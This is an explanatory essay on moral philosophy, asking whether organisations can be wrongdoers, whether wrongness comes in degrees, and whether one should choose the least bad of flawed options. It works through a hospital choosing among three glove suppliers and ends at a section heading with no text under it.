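# Comparing flawed organisations by how much wrong they do

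## What is being compared when organisations are ranked by their wrongs?

Pension funds buying shares, graduates picking employers, voters picking parties and governments picking allies often have to choose among organisations that have all done something wrong. One response is to compare how serious each organisation's wrongs are, using specific facts about its conduct, and let that guide the choice. Others would refuse every flawed option, or exclude whole categories, such as arms makers, without examining individual cases. This disagreement appears in moral philosophy, law, ethical investment and the psychology of judgement.

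In an invented example, a hospital must buy surgical gloves, and three firms can supply them. Firm A belongs to a corporate group that also makes military equipment, and its labour record is nearly clean. Firm B held the passports of 400 migrant workers. It has since repaid the workers' recruitment fees, and it admits outside auditors. Firm C has no findings against it and publishes nothing.

The three files contain different kinds of information, so it is a mistake to read them as larger and smaller amounts of the same thing. The entry against A is a label, "arms company", that people use to settle a verdict on an organisation. It doesn't specify what equipment the group sells, who buys it, or whether the glove business has any part in that trade. The entry against B is a specific wrong, with a method and a number of victims. C's file records no findings, which is what one would expect of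 a well-run firm, but also of a badly run firm that nobody has inspected. A buyer who skims the files might put C first simply because its file contains nothing bad.

### How an organisation can do wrong

"Firm B held the passports" could describe something the firm itself did, or it could be shorthand for what individual people did. Somebody collected the passports, somebody kept the key to the cabinet, and somebody wrote the dormitory rule or let it stand.

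The philosopher Stephanie Collins, in *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023), defines an organisation as a large number of people who fill the roles in a structure. Rules and lines of command coordinate their divided labour, and a collective procedure, which includes the informal culture of the place, guides their decisions. Firms, charities and states all count. For an act to belong to the organisation, Collins argues, members must perform it within the constraints of their roles and because of those roles. By this test, Firm B held passports if its personnel office locked them away under a company rule, but if a night guard stole them to sell, the crime was the guard's.

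Peter French gave the classic argument that such acts are the firm's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* entry, French argued in 1979 and 1984 that firms have internal decision structures, through which they cause events and act intentionally. Such a structure consists of posts and rules about who may decide what. A decision that passes through it properly becomes company policy, and the company's reasons for the policy may differ from the private reasons of the people who signed it. French concluded that because a firm acts on reasons, it can answer for what it does. He at first also called firms "full-fledged" moral persons. Thomas Donaldson objected that firms lack important human capacities, such as the ability to pursue their own happiness. In 1995 French gave up the claim that firms are moral persons but kept the claim that they are moral agents,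 which is the only one of the two that matters for comparing suppliers.

Christian List and Philip Pettit made the case on different grounds, arguing in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents over and above the individuals in them. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) sets out three conditions for being fit to be held responsible. An entity must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, have the information it needs for those judgements or reasonable access to it, and have control over its choices. A rock or a crowd of strangers in a town square fails this test, but a company with a board, a compliance office and the power to change its own rules can plausibly meet all three conditions.

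A sceptic will reply that the company's judgements are only its members' judgements added together. List answers with a well-known puzzle about a court of three judges. The defendant is liable for breach of contract only if the defendant did the act, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid.

Three judges are asked whether a contract was valid, whether it prohibited an act, and whether the defendant did the act. Judge 1 says no only to the first question, Judge 2 only to the second, and Judge 3 only to the third, so each question gets a yes from two of the three judges.

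Every judge thinks the defendant is not liable. But if the court votes on the three questions and derives its ruling from the majority answers, it must rule that the defendant is liable, and so it holds a view that none of its members holds. The same can happen to boards and committees that reason from agreed premises, and it would be strange to attribute the resulting decision to any one member's opinion.

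The practical motive for holding organisations themselves responsible is that individuals sometimes cannot be blamed for the full extent of a wrong. List takes an example from Pettit, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but no individual bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the deaths. Collins explains that this can happen without a cover-up, because people in a large organisation do not know the details of each other's work and often have good reason to trust its rules, which many people made. Pettit argues in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) that members may have excuses that are not available to the company.

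### The individualist reply

Many philosophers reject the idea that a group can be blamed as a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Collective Responsibility* (2005) traces their view to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that groups cannot think or form intentions as groups, and to H. D. Lewis, who in 1948 called collective responsibility "barbarous" because it blames people for what others did. R. S. Downie argued in 1969 that blame requires a morally faulty decision and that only individuals make such decisions.

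Manuel Velasquez accepts that corporations act but denies that they are responsible, because their members bring the actions about. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, Velasquez (2003) argues that a core argument for corporate agency rests on the fallacy of division, which assumes that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. On this view, the intentions people ascribe to firms are "as-if" intentions, meaning that a firm behaves as though it wanted something, but only people have the actual wants.

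Moen (2024), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, challenges the argument from voting. Moen points out that members of a group can act strategically, and so they control the views the group ends up with. In the court example, suppose Judge 1 sees where the votes are heading and answers no on whether the defendant did the act. The majority on that question flips, and the court rules that there is no liability. Either of the other judges could bring about the same result by changing one vote. If each of them could have stopped the ruling and chose not to, the ruling no longer looks like something outside their control.

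This is a good objection to the simple version of the case, where three people decide together and each knows what the others are doing. It has less force against a company with thousands of staff, few of whom know what the others are doing or could predict what their own small refusal would change. The reply doesn't show that the ferry company's failings all come down to individual faults, but the ferry case doesn't prove that the company was to blame either. List points out that although it would be undesirable for there to be no one to blame, this doesn't show that it never happens.

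### Why a ranking can go ahead on either view

The hospital can compare suppliers without settling whether organisations can be responsible in their own right. A collectivist, who thinks they can, reads the sentence about the passports as a report of what Firm B did, while an individualist reads it as a summary of what certain managers, officials and owners did in their roles. To judge how serious it was, both need to know how many workers were affected, for how long, under what rule, whether a worker who asked for a passport got it back, and who knew. Both can then compare those facts with the facts about another supplier.

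An individualist can also still criticise the firm. John Hasnas, whose position the *Business Ethics* entry summarises, thinks it matters very little whether firms are morally responsible. Even if they are not, people can still require a firm to pay restitution, condemn its culture and subject it to regulation. But Hasnas opposes blaming and punishing the firm, because the blame and punishment fall on innocent people.

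The two views do differ in cases like the ferry. Firm B might have ended up with the passports because a recruiter handed them over by habit, the dormitory manager assumed the lawyers had approved it, and the lawyers had never heard of it. A collectivist can call this a grave wrong by Firm B. An individualist has to either find equally grave fault in those few people or treat part of what happened as misfortune, and so may rank Firm B's wrong as less serious. Even so, 400 people went without their passports, and the arrangement would have continued until somebody changed it. A hospital that takes the individualist view has reason to care about both facts when it compares suppliers.

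Whichever view the hospital takes, it should not divide the firm's wrong evenly among all its employees. Virginia Held argued in 1970, in a passage that List quotes, that when an organised group is responsible for a failure, it does not follow that any given member is. List ties individuals' responsibility to the roles they knowingly and voluntarily play in carrying out the group's acts, authorising them, or designing the organisation. Collins takes a stricter view in *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?*, arguing that members share in the authorship of the wrong and gain an excuse only by using their role to signal that they disavow it. A machine operator at Firm B who knew of the passports and kept quiet may have no share in the wrong on List's criterion, but does have one on Collins's.

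### Three questions about the same firm

The statement "Firm B is the worst of the three, so the hospital should drop it" combines answers to three questions, and those answers can support different conclusions.

One thing being compared is the seriousness of the wrong, meaning how bad the conduct was as a wrong, which is different from how much harm it caused. List describes a freak stampede in a town centre in which people get hurt although the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly. This is a case of harm without any wrong. A wrong can also occur without harm. A worker at Firm B who never wanted to travel may have lost nothing by the locked cabinet, but the firm still wronged that worker by taking away the power to leave.

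Organisations can also be compared by how blameworthy they, or the people in them, are. Blame depends on what they knew and could control, as List's conditions show. Two firms might hold the same number of workers' passports for the same length of time, one because its directors wanted a captive workforce and the other because a contractor deceived them despite reasonable checks. The workers are equally badly off in both firms, but the first firm's directors deserve far more blame.

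What an outsider should do is a further question. The *Collective Responsibility* entry distinguishes backward-looking responsibility, which concerns blame for a harm, from forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what an agent can be expected to do to remedy the harm and stop it recurring. Firm B's repayment of the fees is mostly a matter of forward-looking responsibility. It does not make the original confiscation any less bad, but it gives the hospital some evidence of how the firm is likely to behave now, and the auditors give the hospital a way to find out if the firm relapses. So the hospital could judge that B has the worst known conduct of the three and still have a reason to buy from it. The hospital would also have to consider its patients, the other suppliers, and whether its money would make it complicit, meaning that it would contribute to a wrong committed mainly by someone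 else.

### Duties, rankings and verdicts

Philosophers usually compare wrongs by the duties that each act violates or fulfils. W. D. Ross introduced the term "prima facie duty" in 1930 for a duty that counts for or against an act and that other duties can outweigh. Suppose the hospital has promised to renew Firm A's contract and then learns that A's gloves tear. The promise counts in favour of renewing, but patient safety counts against it and outweighs the promise. Ross meant that the duty to keep the promise is real, although the Latin suggests a duty that only seems to hold at first glance. If the hospital breaks the promise for good reason, it may still owe Firm A an explanation or some compensation.

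Some of these duties are consequentialist, which means that their force comes from the good results they bring about or the bad ones they prevent. An example is the duty to keep hospitals supplied during an epidemic. Other duties are deontological, and their force does not depend on producing the best overall result. The usual examples are duties to keep promises and not to coerce people, which many writers on business connect with Immanuel Kant's principle that one should never treat people merely as means. If the managers of Firm B had argued that holding passports kept the factory staffed and producing gloves, they would have been setting a consequentialist duty against a deontological one, and the confiscation could still have been wrong even if they were sincere.

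Ranking options means putting them in order from less bad to worse, while passing a verdict means judging each one wrong or not wrong by a standard. Neither determines the other. Suppose inspectors examine all three firms and the hospital can then put their conduct in a strict order. It could still be that none, one, two or all three of the firms acted wrongly. And if the hospital knows only that all three acted wrongly, any of six orders remains possible. A ranking doesn't need numerical scores either, since one thing can be worse than another even if nobody knows how to measure them.

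If every organisation a buyer is considering does wrong, knowing this doesn't help the buyer choose between them. Ranking the organisations by their wrongs could help, but only if one wrong act can be more seriously wrong than another.

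## Does wrongness come in degrees?

Some of the ancient Stoics held that all moral wrongs are equal. Diogenes Laertius, a biographer of the Greek philosophers, reports their argument that people who make larger and smaller moral mistakes are "equally not acting correctly". A hospital that accepted this could still count its glove suppliers' wrongs, or add up the harm they caused. But it could not treat Firm B's confiscation of passports as a worse wrong than another firm's failure to return a phone call as promised.

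Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, points out that a philosopher today could reach the same conclusion from the meaning of "wrong". A wrong act is one that is not permissible, and every act is either permissible or not, so no act can be more wrong than another.

Thomas Aquinas argued against the Stoics in the thirteenth century. Hurka reports that Aquinas thought a worse motive can make an act more sinful, and that a sin's gravity also depends on what it concerns. In his ranking, sins about property, such as theft, are less grave than sins that affect human life, such as murder, and those are less grave than sins against God, such as blasphemy. Someone without Aquinas's religious beliefs can leave out sins against God and keep the rest of the ranking. A factory that locks its fire exits does a graver wrong than one that cheats its workers of a week's pay, because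 it endangers lives rather than taking property.

Ordinary judgement supports Aquinas. Almost everyone thinks murder is worse than stealing a car, and stealing a car is worse than breaking a promise to have lunch. Hurka adds that people should feel more guilt about a more serious wrong, are more blameworthy for it, and, if wrongdoers deserve punishment at all, deserve more of it. So anyone unsure which of two wrongs is more serious can ask which calls for more guilt. This check needs some care, because a killer who acts from sadistic hatred deserves more blame than one who acts from excessive anger at an injustice, and the difference in blame may be due entirely to motive rather than to how serious the wrong is.

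### A line drawn on a scale

Hurka grants that no act can be more wrong than another, but uses "more seriously wrong" for a related property that does have degrees. By analogy, everyone is either over six feet tall or not, but someone who is six feet ten is further over that line than someone who is six feet one. Similarly, the features that make acts wrong vary in amount. An act either reaches the point of being wrong or doesn't, but acts past that point can still differ in how seriously wrong they are.

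This only works if the features that make acts wrong vary in amount. Hurka takes them from Ross's prima facie duties, which differ in strength. Keeping a promise counts a little in an act's favour, while being a murder counts a great deal against it. An act crosses the line into wrongness when the duties against it outweigh the duties for it. On this view, the Stoics were right that small and large wrongs are equally over the line, but it doesn't follow that they are equally serious.

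### Strength of the duty or size of the gap?

If an act violates a duty and fulfils none, its seriousness depends only on how strong the violated duty is. A wrong act that also has something in its favour is harder to judge. Suppose Firm B kept the passports so that its workers would stay and hospitals would have gloves during an epidemic. Do the gloves make the confiscation a less serious wrong?

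On the absolute strength view, the seriousness of a wrong depends only on the strength of the violated duty. On the gap view, it depends on how much the violated duty outweighs any duty the act fulfils. Hurka uses numbers to show that the two views can rank the same acts in opposite orders. One act violates a duty of strength 10 and fulfils a duty of strength 6. Another violates a duty of strength 6 and fulfils a duty of strength 1. The first act is the more serious wrong on the absolute strength view, but the second is more serious on the gap view, because its gap is 5 and the first act's is 4.

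Subtracting one duty from another assumes a lot about how precisely people can measure them. Hurka replies that people do have rough measures, and think, for example, that the duty not to murder is more than ten times as strong as the duty not to break a promise. A theory like Ross's needs such measures anyway, for example to add up several duties that count against an act. That seems right when comparing murder with missing a lunch appointment. It is less clear that anyone could say whether keeping a worker's passport is three or five times as bad as withholding a month's wages, and a hospital would be unwise to rely on such figures.

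Hurka thinks the gap view is correct for consequentialist duties. Suppose you ought to save ten people from drowning, but you save only six because you don't want to miss a television programme. On the absolute strength view, this is as serious as saving nobody. On the gap view, you get credit for the six, and the seriousness of your wrong depends on the four you didn't save. The gap has to be an amount, not a proportion. Otherwise, giving a child one sweet when you owed two would be a more serious wrong than saving six people when you should have saved ten.

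Deontological duties seem to Hurka to work differently. If someone steals money to repay a debt, and does repay it, the duty to repay may be almost as strong as the duty not to steal. On the gap view the theft should then be only a minor wrong, but it doesn't seem to be. If a surgeon kidnaps and kills a homeless person and uses the organs to save five patients, Hurka thinks the surgeon should not feel much less guilt than other killers. He expects that a court would impose the standard punishment for murder with only minor mitigation. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon has a duty not to kill his daughter and an equally strong duty to let the Greek fleet sail for Troy, but a hostile goddess makes it impossible to fulfil both, and he kills his daughter. The gap is close to zero, yet Aeschylus presents the killing as a horrible wrong. Hurka puts little weight on this case because some philosophers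 deny that such conflicts are possible.

The absolute strength view also faces a problem in the surgeon case. Suppose that killing one innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least twenty. On this view, a surgeon who kills one person to save nineteen does exactly as serious a wrong as a surgeon who kills one to save two or nobody. Hurka finds this hard to accept. A better motive can't explain the difference in seriousness, because the difference remains even if all the surgeons kill only for the fee. Hurka therefore proposes a mixed view for deontological wrongs, which gives some weight to absolute strength and some to the gap.

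If saving 20 lives is just enough to make the killing permissible, the duty not to kill must be as strong as the duty to save 20. We can then measure a wrong's seriousness in lives that someone wrongly fails to save. On the absolute strength view, killing one to save five is as serious as failing to save 20. On the gap view it is as serious as failing to save 15, and on a mixed view that weights the two equally, the figure is 17.5. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below.

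| Lives saved by killing one person | Absolute strength view | Gap view | Mixed view (equal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 19 | 20 | 1 | 10.5 |

On the mixed view, saving one more life usually makes little difference. If a killer saves three people instead of two, the act's wrongness falls from 19 to 18.5. But if a killer saves twenty instead of nineteen, it falls from 10.5 to zero, because the act is no longer wrong. Derek Parfit described killing one person to save one fewer than would justify it as only "slightly wrong", which fits the gap view. Hurka thinks that when the duty is deontological, crossing into wrongness matters more than Parfit's description suggests.

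The mixed view can also rank the two acts that the other two views rank in opposite orders, if those acts violate deontological duties. With equal weights, the 10-and-6 act scores 7 and the 6-and-1 act scores 5.5. The order reverses only if absolute strength gets less than a fifth of the weight.

Hurka admits to having no decisive argument against using the gap view for every kind of wrong, and to finding the mixed view untidy. The case for the mixed view depends on intuitions about surgeons that not everyone will share. This doesn't matter much for most comparisons of organisations. If Firm B kept the passports just to save money on recruitment, no duty favoured keeping them, and all three views give the same answer. The views disagree only when the wrong act itself did some good or made it possible. A donation that Firm B made to a children's charity in the same year was a separate act,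 so it doesn't make the confiscation less serious on any of the three views.

Hurka also asks whether right acts can be more or less importantly right. Nobody deserves praise for not murdering or not lying, since others expect this, but doing a great deal of good can deserve it. Jean Chrétien, the former Canadian prime minister, is proud of keeping Canada out of the Iraq War, and Hurka thinks the pride is fitting if the decision was right, because it prevented so much harm. If the same holds for companies, Firm A earns no credit for not taking its workers' passports, though it could earn some by ending a glove shortage.

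### Theories that leave no room for degrees

Some moral theories cannot produce these rankings. An act passes Immanuel Kant's best-known test only if everyone could act on the principle behind it. If everyone made lying promises, nobody would believe them, and the practice of promising that the liar exploits would not exist. That situation contradicts itself, so a lying promise fails the test. Hurka observes that a situation either contradicts itself or doesn't, so all the acts that fail this test fail it equally.

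Kant's other test, which forbids treating people merely as means, also doesn't allow for degrees of wrongness. Treating someone even slightly as an end is enough to avoid treating them merely as a means, so an act either passes or fails. By either test, a lying promise to have lunch is as seriously wrong as murder and would seem to deserve the same punishment. Hurka counts this against the theory. A Kantian could try to rank wrongs by something else, such as how much freedom the victim lost, but that ranking would not come from Kant's tests.

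Henry Sidgwick and Alan Donagan thought a coherent set of duties should include its exceptions, so that duties never conflict, such as a duty not to kill an innocent person except to save at least twenty. This version does better than Kant's tests, since the duty not to kill can still be stronger than the duty to keep promises. But a surgeon who kills one person to save five and a surgeon who kills one to save two break the same rule equally. Hurka thinks the killing that saves only two is worse, and this theory cannot explain why. Many company codes of conduct take this form. An auditor can use such a code to list breaches, but has to look outside it to tell which of two breaches of the same rule was worse.

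### Ranking without a line

Utilitarians judge acts by how much well-being they produce. Traditionally they have added that only the best available act is right and that every other act is wrong. In *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* (2006), Norcross drops this second claim. He argues that morality fundamentally only ranks the available acts and shows how much better or worse each is than the others. If the best thing a doctor can do about an epidemic in a remote village is to go and help, there is, on his view, no further fact about whether the doctor is required to go.

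Norcross's main argument concerns giving to charity. Suppose that everyone with a certain income must give 10 per cent of it. Smith is hesitating between 9 and 10 per cent, and Jones between 11 and 12. In each case the extra money is $5,000 and would do the same good. If the line between right and wrong mattered, it should be more important to persuade Smith, who might fall short of the duty, than Jones, who will exceed it either way. Norcross says no utilitarian would think so. Any choice of line also looks arbitrary. People care much more about coming first in a race than about coming seventh instead of eighth, but they also give medals to the top three, and could just as well honour those three equally. These are conventions, and Norcross thinks a rule of 10 per cent is one too.

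The argument is for people already drawn to consequentialism. Norcross concedes that a similar argument is hard to construct against duties such as keeping promises, because keeping a promise is clearly different from breaking it, however close the results. Firm B's case is more like the promise than the 10 per cent, because a worker who asked for a passport either got it back or didn't.

In *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, Lawlor (2009) argues that there is nothing odd about deriving an absolute property from one that comes in degrees. For example, whether someone wins a long jump competition depends on the length of their jump, but winning doesn't come in degrees. Lawlor also thinks the charity case shows only that consequentialists don't care about permissibility, not that nothing is impermissible.

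*Right and Wrong* (McElwee 2022) sets out a further problem with the charity case, which Gerald Lang found. Suppose the choice is between moving Smith from 9 to 10 per cent and moving Jones from 10 to 11. A utilitarian should again be indifferent. But if Smith moves, they act equally well, and if Jones moves, Jones acts better than Smith. Norcross's reasoning would then imply that facts about which act is better don't matter, but the scalar view consists of those facts. This seems to me a decisive objection to the charity argument, although the scalar view could still be true for other reasons.

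McElwee replies to the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that a line can be fuzzy without being arbitrary. A moderately affluent person who gives away half of their income clearly acts permissibly, and one who gives a pittance clearly doesn't. It may be impossible to say exactly where the line falls, but it is also impossible to say exactly where baldness or redness begins.

McElwee mainly objects that the scalar view leaves out obligation. Calling an act obligatory means that a person *must* do it, which is stronger than saying it is highly recommended. McElwee explains this force through feelings. Someone who violates an obligation without an excuse deserves blame from others and ought to feel guilt, and a theory that only ranks acts doesn't explain when people should feel blame or guilt. Outrage at people-traffickers is a fitting response to what they do, even if it has no useful effect.

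Norcross considered defining wrong acts as those it would be best to punish, but rejected the idea using the example of Agnes. Agnes has always done as much good as possible, but punishing her as a scapegoat would do slightly more good than leaving her alone. The definition would therefore imply that she has done wrong, which is absurd. McElwee agrees about Agnes but replies that punishing is an action, while blame is a feeling. Punishing Agnes might be useful, but she has done nothing that makes it fitting to blame her.

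Kagan (2025), in *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, defends the line between right and wrong on different grounds. Kagan argues that acting wrongly is a mistake because it means failing to act on a morally decisive reason. An outsider may have no stronger reason to persuade Smith than to persuade Jones, but it should matter to Smith whether Smith is making a mistake, and a ranking of options from better to worse doesn't show which ones are mistakes.

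Neither critic objects to ranking. Kagan notes that if giving $1,000 to charity is the best option, a traditional utilitarian can hold that giving $500 and giving $100 are both wrong and that giving $100 is worse. McElwee compares a ranking to a consumer magazine, which is little use if it names only the best car and the reader can't afford that one and wants to know the next best. Similarly, a hospital whose ideal supplier doesn't exist needs to know which of the available suppliers is best.

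Some philosophers try to keep the words "right" and "wrong" within a scalar view. In the later book *Morality by Degrees* (2020), Norcross proposes that an act counts as right if it is at least as good as a relevant alternative, and that the conversation determines which alternative is relevant. Kagan does not see how to reconcile this with a view that was supposed to do without any account of rightness. In *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way* (2018), Sinhababu compares "right" to "tall". A seven-storey building is tall in a small town but not in midtown Manhattan, and its being tall is not a further fact beyond its height.

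Sinhababu illustrates degrees of wrongness with Betsy, who promised to see a documentary with her friend Daniel but stayed at home to play video games. This was wrong, but she could have done worse by burgling Daniel's house while he was out, or by going to the cinema as promised and blowing it up. Breaking the promise is morally much closer to keeping it than to mass murder. This is a good reason to want more than two categories, but it doesn't support letting the line between right and wrong move with the conversation. McElwee objects that a roomful of people with very lax standards doesn't make lax conduct permissible. Likewise, a glove manufacturer should not count as innocent just because the people discussing it have only worse manufacturers in mind.

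### Acts that are partly right and partly wrong

Peterson, in *Ethics in the Gray Area*, defends the "gradualist hypothesis" that some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. This differs from Hurka's claim that some wrong acts are more seriously wrong than others. Murder is worse than speeding even if both are simply wrong. A supplier might pay less than the legal minimum wage because it would otherwise have to close, in a town with no other employer. Hurka would decide which duty is stronger, conclude that the low pay was either right or wrong, and then, if it was wrong, ask how serious the wrong was. A gradualist could instead conclude that it was partly right and partly wrong.

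Peterson divides the hypothesis into two claims. The first, about language, is that people have, and should have, concepts such as "somewhat right". The second is that some acts fit those concepts. The first could be true even if the second were false, just as the word "unicorn" has a meaning although there are no unicorns.

The evidence about language comes from three online surveys. The respondents were 715 engineering ethics students at Texas A&M University in 2019, another 578 in 2020, and 182 Americans who had voted in the 2016 election. They used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate their agreement with several statements, although many of the students saw only some of them. The average scores were as follows.

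| Statement | 2019 students | 2020 students | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral rightness and wrongness come in degrees | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Colours come in degrees | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Scientific evidence comes in degrees | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Truth in mathematics comes in degrees | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Respondents also completed a sentence about lying when a lie would have the best consequences. The most popular answer in every survey was that such a lie is sometimes both right to some degree and wrong to some degree. This answer was chosen by 88.2 per cent of the 2019 students, who had four options, 75.0 per cent of the 2020 students, who had five, and 58.9 per cent of the voters, who had six. The 2020 list included an answer meant to capture Hurka's notion that some acts are more seriously wrong or more importantly right than others, and no more than 5.8 per cent chose it.

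People called some acts partly right and partly wrong, but not all. In the 2019 survey, 91.3 per cent of the students said a man who lied about his qualifications to get a job was simply wrong to do so. When an airline captain lied to passengers about engine trouble to prevent panic, 71.5 per cent called it partly right and partly wrong. Across all the tasks, only 4 per cent of the students consistently treated right and wrong as all or nothing.

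However, the wording of the answers had a large effect. Some of the voters read about a woman who exaggerates the benefits of a COVID vaccine to get her 80-year-old father to take it. When the mixed answer was on a list, 46.5 per cent chose it, but only 16.1 per cent of those who answered in their own words said anything similar. In another test, the answers began with a statement that there were reasons for and against the act. Support for the mixed answer then fell from 55.8 to 19.5 per cent for the captain, but rose from 10.5 to 27.6 per cent for the man who lied about his qualifications. The fall suggests that many people who tick "right to some degree, but also wrong to some degree" mean only that there are reasons for and against the act, which Ross would accept. The rise doesn't fit this explanation, so the results are inconclusive.

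The low score for Hurka's notion is weak evidence against it, because the question was about one kind of lie and seriousness is mainly a way of comparing different wrongs. Also, respondents could pick only one answer, so someone who chose the mixed verdict might well agree that murder is a more serious wrong than theft.

Even a perfect survey could show only that competent English speakers use "wrong" as a word with degrees. That would support the claim about language, but it would not help determine whether underpaying workers to save a factory is partly right, because that depends on what the owners owe the workers.

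### Different situations and harder choices

The hospital has to compare wrongs from different situations, because its suppliers did not all face the same choice. Some definitions of degrees of wrongness don't allow this. Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that one act is more right than another in a given situation if, with only those two options, the first would be right and the second wrong. This ranks only the options open to one person at one time. Brown (2016), in *The rightest theory of degrees of rightness*, objects that people also compare acts that nobody had to choose between. Someone who uses a phone in a cinema may act wrongly, but less wrongly than someone who causes a major accident by using a phone while driving a heavy lorry.

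Comparisons of organisations nearly always involve acts that aren't options for the same people. Firm B's managers could hold the passports or return them, while a chemical company's managers could treat their waste or dump it in a river. Hurka's account can handle such cases because the strength of a duty doesn't depend on both acts being options for the same person.

Situations also differ in how hard it was to do better. Gustafsson (2016), in *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, gives a measure of wrongness that takes this difficulty into account. If every option is easy, an act's degree of wrongness is how much worse its results are than the best available. For example, if the options are worth 100, 99 and 0, choosing the option worth 99 is wrong to degree 1, and choosing the one worth 0 is wrong to degree 100.

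Gustafsson then gives each option an easiness between 0 (impossible) and 1 (no difficulty at all). This means how easily a person can bring themselves to choose it, and not how likely they are to succeed. Throwing yourself on a landmine to save your fellow soldiers is easy to carry out and very hard to choose. The simplest formula multiplies the shortfall by the easiness of the better option:

W(x) = the largest value of (V(y) − V(x)) × E(y)

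Here W is the degree of wrongness, V the value of an act's results, E the act's easiness, x the act in question and y any available act. Suppose someone does an act worth 10 when they could have done one worth 100. If the better act has an easiness of 0.1, the wrongness is 90 × 0.1, or 9. If its easiness is 0.9, the wrongness is 81.

An earlier formula by Björn Eriksson also divided by the easiness of the act the person actually did, and Folke Tersman found a case where this gives an implausible result. Three options are worth 101, 100 and 0, with easiness 0.1, 0.001 and 0.899. On Eriksson's formula, the act worth 100 is wrong to degree 100 and the act worth 0 only to degree 11.2, so the second-best act is almost nine times as wrong as the worst. Gustafsson drops the division, which gives 0.1 and 10.1 instead.

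The simple formula counts only one better option at a time. Suppose someone does an act worth 0 when the alternative was worth 1,000 and had an easiness of 0.5. The wrongness is 500. If we add an option worth 500 with an easiness of 0.99, the act seems worse because a decent option was so easy, but the formula still gives 500. Gustafsson's final proposal instead weights each unit of value by how easily the person could have achieved at least that much. The first 500 units count at 0.99 and the next 500 at 0.5, which gives 495 + 250, or 745.

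This fits a common reaction to Firm B, which could have ended its wrong by unlocking a cabinet. But it is unclear what makes an act easy for a company. If it depends on what the directors could bring themselves to do, callous directors make the company's wrongs less serious, which can't be right. If it depends on cost, the wrongs of a company that has built its whole business on captive labour count as less serious because reform would ruin it. McElwee treats difficulty and sacrifice as affecting whether blame is fitting, and this seems a better way to treat them for organisations. The hospital can then judge how serious the confiscation was and consider separately whether anyone at Firm B had an excuse.

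To compare its suppliers, the hospital only needs to assume that some wrongs are more serious than others, and it can assume this whether or not there is a line between right and wrong. Hurka and Kagan draw that line and rank the acts on the wrong side of it, while Norcross ranks all acts without drawing a line. On either approach, holding 400 people's passports can be far worse than failing to return a phone call. But Norcross would say only that the least bad supplier did better than the others, while Hurka could add that it still acted wrongly.

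## If every option is flawed, should one choose the least bad?

The basic case for the lesser-evil principle, as Garcia Gibson (2018) gives it in *Two views on political lesser evil*, is that a person who must choose between evils should choose the smaller one, other things being equal. Few people would deny this, but people disagree about whether the options considered are really the only ones, whether anyone can rank them, and whether other things are equal.

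Telling the hospital that it must choose between Firms A, B and C assumes that it has no other options. The hospital might extend its current contract for three months while it inspects Firm C, or join another hospital's order. Garcia Gibson notes that politicians often defend harmful acts as necessary to prevent something worse when nothing worse was coming or the act could not have prevented it. A buyer should be especially careful when the person who says there is no alternative would profit from the sale.

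The principle also requires ranking the options, which depends only partly on each organisation's record. A one-year contract with Firm B, conditional on clean audits, may be better than an open-ended contract with Firm C.

Refusing to choose is also an option, and it has effects. A hospital that buys from none of the three firms has to cancel operations, while a graduate with savings who turns down three bad employers may harm nobody. So the ranking has to include refusal, which is sometimes the least bad option.

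Philosophers often discuss a more demanding version of the principle, in which the chooser does the lesser evil. Nagel, in *War and Massacre*, describes the utilitarian view that someone who can prevent a great evil by producing a smaller one should do so. The hospital, by contrast, would not take anyone's passport by buying from Firm B. The debate usually concerns killing, torture and lying, and conclusions about these apply to a buyer only as far as buying from a wrongdoer means sharing in the wrong.

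### Ranked advice and gentle murder

Suppose a mother tells her teenage son not to drink at a party, and adds that if he does drink, he must phone her for a lift and not drive home. She hasn't withdrawn the first instruction by adding the second. If he drinks and phones, she can be angry that he drank and glad that he phoned. Philosophers call her instruction to phone a contrary-to-duty imperative, because it applies when someone doesn't do what they ought to do.

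It is surprisingly hard to state the logic of such advice without contradiction. James Forrester showed this in 1984 with the gentle murder paradox, which Hector-Neri Castañeda called the deepest paradox of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, sets out the steps. Smith ought not to murder Jones. But a violent murder is worse than a gentle one, so it ought to be the case that if Smith murders Jones, he does it gently. Now suppose that Smith does murder Jones. The argument continues:

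1. Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
2. Murdering Jones gently entails murdering Jones.
3. Therefore, Smith ought to murder Jones.

This contradicts the duty that the argument started with. The argument relies on two principles that standard systems of deontic logic accept. The first lets us infer that Smith ought to murder gently from the fact that he murders and the premise "it ought to be that if Smith murders, he murders gently". The second is that if someone ought to do something, they ought to do whatever it entails.

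Joaquin reports that logicians have proposed many solutions and agreed on none. Forrester suspected that the principle about entailment was at fault. Joaquin thinks the paradox is badly formulated, because "ought" should govern commands to Smith rather than descriptions of what Smith does, and no rule leads from the fact that gentle murder is murder to a command to murder. But blocking only that last step still leaves Smith with an unconditional duty to murder Jones gently, which is also a bad result. It seems better to reject the earlier step, in which Smith's decision to murder turns a conditional duty into an unconditional one. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer 2019) treats conditional duties in this way. If Smith is not going to refrain from murder, he ought to murder gently, but this never becomes an unconditional duty.

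The same holds for advice about organisations. A campaigner might tell a collector of luxury watches not to buy any, and add that if the collector does buy one, it should come from the brand that treats its miners best. The brand can't quote this as a recommendation to buy its watches.

### Free to refuse, but not to choose the worse

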